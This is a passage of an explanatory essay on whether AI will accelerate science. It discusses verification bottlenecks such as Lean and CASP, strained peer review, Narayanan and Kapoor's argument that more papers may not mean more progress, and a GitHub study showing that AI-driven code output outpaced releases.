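AI that doesn't wait for people to check results might build on a mistake. If a proof depends on ten earlier results, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. A model that formalised every result before using it would largely avoid this problem and could keep going without human referees. Mathematics might then advance much faster than any person could follow.

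### Is there a Lean for experiments?

Lean can check a theorem without observing the world because the theorem's truth depends only on definitions and rules. Whether a drug works also depends on facts that somebody has to measure. A formal proof could show that a conclusion follows from the data and certain assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. Tests of scientific software have a similar weakness. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites a case in which a program written by an AI coding agent passed its numerical tests, but the supervising physicist found that one of the physical calculations was invalid.

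Biology's closest equivalent to Lean may be CASP, a contest in predicting protein shapes. Every two years, its organisers ask for predictions of shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published, and software scores the answers. AlphaFold's results in 2020 convinced many biologists almost at once. But each test depends on a new measurement, and software that does well in the contest can still be wrong about an unusual protein later. AlphaFold partly makes up for this by giving a confidence score for each part of a prediction. Researchers who ask the same type of question thousands of times can therefore build something like an automatic checker, but only after somebody has made enough measurements to test it.

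Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) makes the same argument as DeBardeleben about abundant ideas and slow tests, but its examples show that better ideas can save some testing. Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two candidates, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of his worked, but two of Co-Scientist's did. Five drugs are too few to establish a success rate, and results in cells may not hold in patients. But if the advantage holds up, researchers will waste fewer experiments.

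A more famous example involves the microbiologist José Penadés, whose team took most of a decade to work out how some bacteria spread antibiotic resistance. Given the same problem, Co-Scientist listed five explanations within two days and ranked the team's unpublished answer first. Penadés knew it was right only because his team had already done the experiments. A team starting with the list might have saved years of searching, but would still have had to test at least the top explanation.

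### More papers than reviewers can read

Where software can't check a result, science relies mainly on reviewers. Jimenez and colleagues write that AI already generates manuscripts faster than people can evaluate them. They mention that arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before review, publicised sanctions because so many papers contained invented citations. They also worry that false results will enter the literature and be used to train the next models. Google DeepMind adds that good writing no longer helps reviewers identify good work. This is evidence that review is under strain, but neither source measures how much longer it now takes.

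The wait for review could grow quickly if AI increases submissions. Suppose a journal can review 100 papers a month. If it receives 110 a month, after a year it has a backlog of 120 papers, or a little over a month's work. If AI raises submissions to 200 a month, the backlog after a year is 1,200 papers, and a new paper waits a year to be reviewed.

AI reviewers could prevent much of the delay in peer review, since Hebenstreit and colleagues' figures suggest that most of the time is spent waiting for people. Many journals and funders ban reviewers from using AI, though some reviewers use it secretly. Google DeepMind suggests giving AI objective tasks first, such as finding errors. Judging which work matters is harder to hand over to AI, and Jimenez and colleagues fear that AI reviewers would favour proposals that resemble past ones.

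Even an excellent AI reviewer would have only what the authors submitted. It could find a wrong calculation in seconds but might have no way to tell whether a chemical had contaminated the samples. In experimental fields, instant review would therefore speed up publication more than it sped up validation.

### Could AI slow science?

In *Could AI slow science?*, published in July 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that more papers could mean less progress. The rate of publication rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by the measures they review, progress stayed constant or slowed. For example, in 1970 about 90% of Nobel-winning discoveries were less than 20 years old, compared with 50% in 2015. They compare using AI to produce more papers with adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

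They give several reasons why the extra papers might do harm. Scientists can't read everything, so in a crowded field they concentrate on work that is already famous and miss new ideas. Universities reward the number of papers, which discourages risky projects. AI also makes it easier to produce flawed research. None of more than 400 papers on using AI to diagnose COVID-19 led to a clinically useful tool. And AI that predicts well from a wrong theory could help the theory survive, as astronomers once kept the theory that the Earth was at the centre of the universe by adding more circles to the planets' paths.

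The evidence that extra papers do harm is weaker than the evidence that they add little. If the number of breakthroughs stays the same while the number of papers multiplies, most of the new papers may be useless without hindering other research. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the Nobel figures could also mean that committees now take longer to recognise great work.

The best reply came from a reader, who pointed out that the essay discusses AI much like the language models of July 2025, while the AI leaders it answers were predicting what very different future systems would do. The October release supports the reader's point, at least in mathematics, because it solved hundreds of problems that people had been unable to. An AI that can read every paper in a field also has less reason to concentrate on the famous ones, though it may have learned people's preference for them from its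 training data.

This reply is less effective against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about understanding. They recount how the mathematician William Thurston proved so many important theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that students stopped entering the field. Thurston thought it still had interesting questions, and that neighbouring fields would have advanced faster if people had kept working on it. Xiaolei Wu told Proofs and Prompts that the October release had solved almost all the major open problems in his part of group theory. If students now avoid that field, fewer people will understand it even as the number of theorems grows. Whether this slows mathematics depends on whether AI can also decide which questions are worth asking. The loss of understanding matters less where people mainly want a practical result, and Narayanan and Kapoor give weather forecasting and making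 new materials as examples.

### What happened when AI sped up programming

In software, researchers have measured output growing faster than useful results. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. The table shows output after developers had adopted automatic code completion, agents that work alongside them, and agents that work alone, as a multiple of what it would have been without these tools.

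| What developers produced | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. More new apps also appeared, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces the researchers examined. Either many of the extra apps were poor or users had not found them yet, and the data don't show which.

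Demirer and colleagues think people slowed the later stages, such as reviewing changes and managing releases. Their figures fit a model in which AI's output is a very poor substitute for human effort. On the θ scale that Benjamin Jones uses, their estimate is −3, compared with the −1 he considers typical of research. With two equal inputs, even unlimited code would then multiply the next stage's output by at most 1.26, a gain of about a quarter, instead of 2. But the model has no ceiling if AI takes over every stage, because the limit comes from people doing the later work.

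The 30% figure is a poor forecast for science. The researchers warn that their numbers may not apply to other fields, and they left out software that companies write for their own use. They also couldn't measure directly whether the software got better, and a single release or discovery can matter more than a thousand others.

The danger of measuring progress by the stage that AI has sped up most does carry over to science. Counting AI-written manuscripts is like counting commits, and a better measure would be how many findings other researchers confirm and use. Science may lose even more of AI's gains between the first stage and the last, because a developer can release an app the day it is finished, while a drug needs years of trials. The study also implies that a modest improvement near the end of the process can be worth more than a huge one at the start. An AI that halved the time needed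 to confirm findings might therefore do more for science than one that wrote ten times as many papers.

### Findings that AI can use by itself

Supporters of the fast forecast have an answer to all this. If AI resembles Byrnes's enterprising immigrant, it can put its own discoveries to work without persuading anyone to adopt them. How far this is true depends on the finding:

| Finding | Who could use it first | Could AI use it without outside agreement? |
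|---|---|---|
| A theorem | An AI proving the next theorem | Yes, and safely if Lean has checked it |
| A cheaper way to train AI | The company that found it | Yes, if the company allows it and has the computing power |
| A better recipe for making a protein | A self-driving laboratory | Yes, after repeating the experiment |
| A longer-lasting battery | A manufacturer | In the AI's own robots, but not in other people's cars |
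| A drug | Doctors and patients | No |
| Evidence that a common habit shortens life | The public | No, because people have to change the habit |

The claim that results need not wait for outsiders is strongest for AI research. A company can test a new training method, adopt it the same week without waiting for customers or journals to accept it, and use the improved model to look for the next one. AI research could speed up a great deal while hospitals and factories changed very little, and people outside the company might not notice until it released a new model.

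Physical autonomy would also let companies use some engineering results before others adopt them. A company whose robots built its own factories could use a new alloy in them as soon as its test results were good enough, even if other manufacturers had not yet retrained their engineers. It would still need outside agreement for uses where a failure could hurt other people, such as bridges and airliners.

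Better AI also helps indirectly with findings that people have to use. It might design a drug that is easier to test, or explain the evidence more clearly to doctors. But even if AI can use its own results, patients still have to receive a treatment to benefit from it. If discovery became ten times faster and adoption stayed the same, the main effect at first would be a longer list of treatments that hardly anyone received.

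People can take years to check and use a result even when the treatment is already on sale, as happened with stomach ulcers. In 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published evidence linking ulcers to a bacterium that antibiotics could kill. It took ten years for an expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health to recommend antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. Researchers needed part of that time to run trials showing that ulcers did not return after treatment, and many doctors took longer to give up the belief that stress and acid were to blame. An autonomous AI might have organised the trials sooner and sent every doctor the results the day they came in, but each patient would still have needed a doctor willing to prescribe the antibiotics.
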